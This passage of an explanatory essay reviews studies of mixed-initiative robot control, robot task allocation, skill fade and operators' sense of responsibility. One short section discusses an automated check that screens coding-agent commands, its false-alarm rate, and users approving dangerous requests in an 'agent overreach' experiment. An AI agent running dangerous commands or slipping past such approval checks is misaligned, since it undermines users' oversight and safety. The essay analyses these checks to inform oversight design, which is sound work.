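The advantage did not carry over to a real robot. Twelve people drove one through part of a university building, looking for soft toys that represented victims and marking their positions on a floor plan. They took 366 seconds on average with the joypad alone, 328 seconds under human-initiative control and 350 seconds under mixed-initiative control. Human-initiative control was significantly faster than the joypad, but mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from either. Participants used the three versions in different orders, so practice should not have favoured any of them.

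Chiou and colleagues think the operators and the software kept overriding each other. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box that was not on the map. The software treated this as poor progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. There were 15 switches per trial under mixed-initiative control, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch. Trials with more switches by the software took longer, but the switches may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often when people were already slow.

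The software waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could act again, which was too short to prevent these conflicts. A longer wait would let operators finish what they were doing but leave a neglected robot standing still for longer. Chiou and colleagues instead suggest giving the software more information about what the operator is trying to do.

Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, added a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. When the operator looked away from the control screen, the software kept the robot in autonomous mode or switched it to that mode. The original software had sometimes handed control of a struggling robot to operators who were busy comparing shapes, which frustrated some of them.

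Eight people tried both versions. With the webcam, they averaged 8.5 correct answers on the shapes, compared with 7.6 without it, and rated their workload at 30 rather than 35. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they took almost the same time to explore the arena with both versions. Head direction is also an imperfect measure of cognitive availability, since a person can face the screen while thinking about something else.

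*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) combines this measure with a prediction of where the operator intends to go. One of its rules switches to autonomous driving if the operator is unavailable and does not seem to be exploring. A rule like this could prevent some of the conflicts seen in the university building, where the software had no way to recognise exploration.

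Letting software do the switching may also leave operators less aware of the situation. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared robot-initiated with human-initiated switching in a simulated office. Robot-initiated switching improved efficiency and reduced workload, but participants reported better situation awareness when they did the switching themselves. An operator who has lost track of the robot would struggle to take over if the software failed.

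### Letting a robot assign the work

Software can also allocate whole tasks before work begins. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people build Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. The robot could only fetch parts, while the two people could fetch and build. The participant assigned all the tasks, chose only their own, or left all the assignments to the robot's scheduling software. The software set the task order in every case.

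| Who assigned the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant chose their own, robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The team was slower when participants had more authority, mostly because participants took 285 seconds longer than the robot to plan. Their plans also added 62 seconds to assembly. Each participant planned each kind of assignment only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

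Participants who chose only their own tasks gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot would have given them, and those who assigned everyone's tasks gave themselves about 11% more. Gombolay and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment, when looking through the data, so it needs confirmation. In a second experiment, they replaced the robot with a person who worked at the same pace. Participants who chose only their own tasks then took on about 11% less work than the scheduling software would have given them. People may therefore have taken on extra work in the first experiment because their partner was a robot, which they perhaps trusted less than a person.

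Gombolay and colleagues expected people to want some say in the assignments, but most preferred to leave them to the robot. One participant called planning for three workers a headache, but another said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". People who pay to make an easy choice, such as picking a coloured shape, may still be glad to give up one that takes five minutes of arithmetic.

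### Automatic approval in coding agents

Developers of coding agents similarly have to decide which actions need a user's approval. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, meant to replace manual approval, stopped 89% of the dangerous commands planted in its test, far more than the testers did.

Stopping dangerous requests does not by itself make the check useful, since software that blocked every request would stop them all. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the check also flags 1% of harmless ones, most of its flags will be false alarms, like the fault alarms that people learn to ignore.

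If the software blocked everything it flagged, the agent would have to find another way to do about ten harmless things in every 1,000 requests. If the software asked the user instead, the user would have far fewer requests to read and more reason to read them. But if the user approved 40% of the bad requests, as people did in the experiment on agent overreach, the software and the user together would stop only 53% of dangerous commands. That is about four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped, but well below the share that the software would stop alone.

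### What the operator knows and the software does not

A person may overrule the software for a good reason that its model leaves out. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators used rules of thumb to produce plans quickly, and sometimes did better than optimisation algorithms. In their own study, participants had little chance to do this because the scheduling software already had the expected time for every task.

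Letting operators override the software preserves this knowledge but also reintroduces their biases. Software that measures only speed cannot distinguish an operator who takes the joypad to read a hazard sign from one who simply likes driving. Software that learns from overrides has the same difficulty. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, the approvals look random to the robot, so it may settle for a low level of autonomy, which is safe but wastes people's time at every push door.

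Comparing results when operators override the software with results when they leave it alone would give some evidence of whether overrides help. The situations compared would have to be similar, since operators probably step in more often when things are already going badly.

### Fading skills

Operators get less practice when the machine does more, and automatic allocation can make this worse. If their skills fade, the software will correctly estimate that they do worse than the machine and give them even less to do.

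A planner can avoid this if it counts practice as part of the reward. In the earlier example, taking over for five clear steps loses 1.5 points. Suppose this practice keeps the operator's success rate on the next errand at 95%, when it would otherwise drop to 85%. If that errand is noisy and the operator has to drive all five steps, the practice gains 5 points, so it is worthwhile if the chance of noise is above 30%. However, it is difficult to measure how fast skills fade, and none of the planning models described here includes this.

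### Who feels responsible

Organisations often put a person in charge of a machine so that someone will answer for what it does. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people still feel responsible when software restricts what they can do. They analysed data from 274 people who watched ten short videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. After each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The software left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available, removing the least suitable first. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the software and its developer were.

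People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had done less to cause it. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The effect on the software's perceived responsibility is less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and those with six.

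Restricting people's choices improved their accuracy only when a single action remained. Removing two or four of the worst actions made no detectable difference, perhaps because people were already avoiding them. Leaving two actions available would therefore have preserved people's sense of responsibility without making the drone detectably safer, while leaving one would have made the drone safer but weakened that sense.

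People given only one action may have judged their own role correctly, because they could only approve or reject the software's choice, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering meaningless choices just to make people feel responsible. Otherwise, an operator could take the blame for a crash that the software left them no way to prevent.

The participants were not trained drone supervisors, and their decisions had no real consequences. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible a court or an employer would hold them. The software never took control of the drone. Operators might feel even less responsible if software could take control from them, or more responsible if they could take it back.
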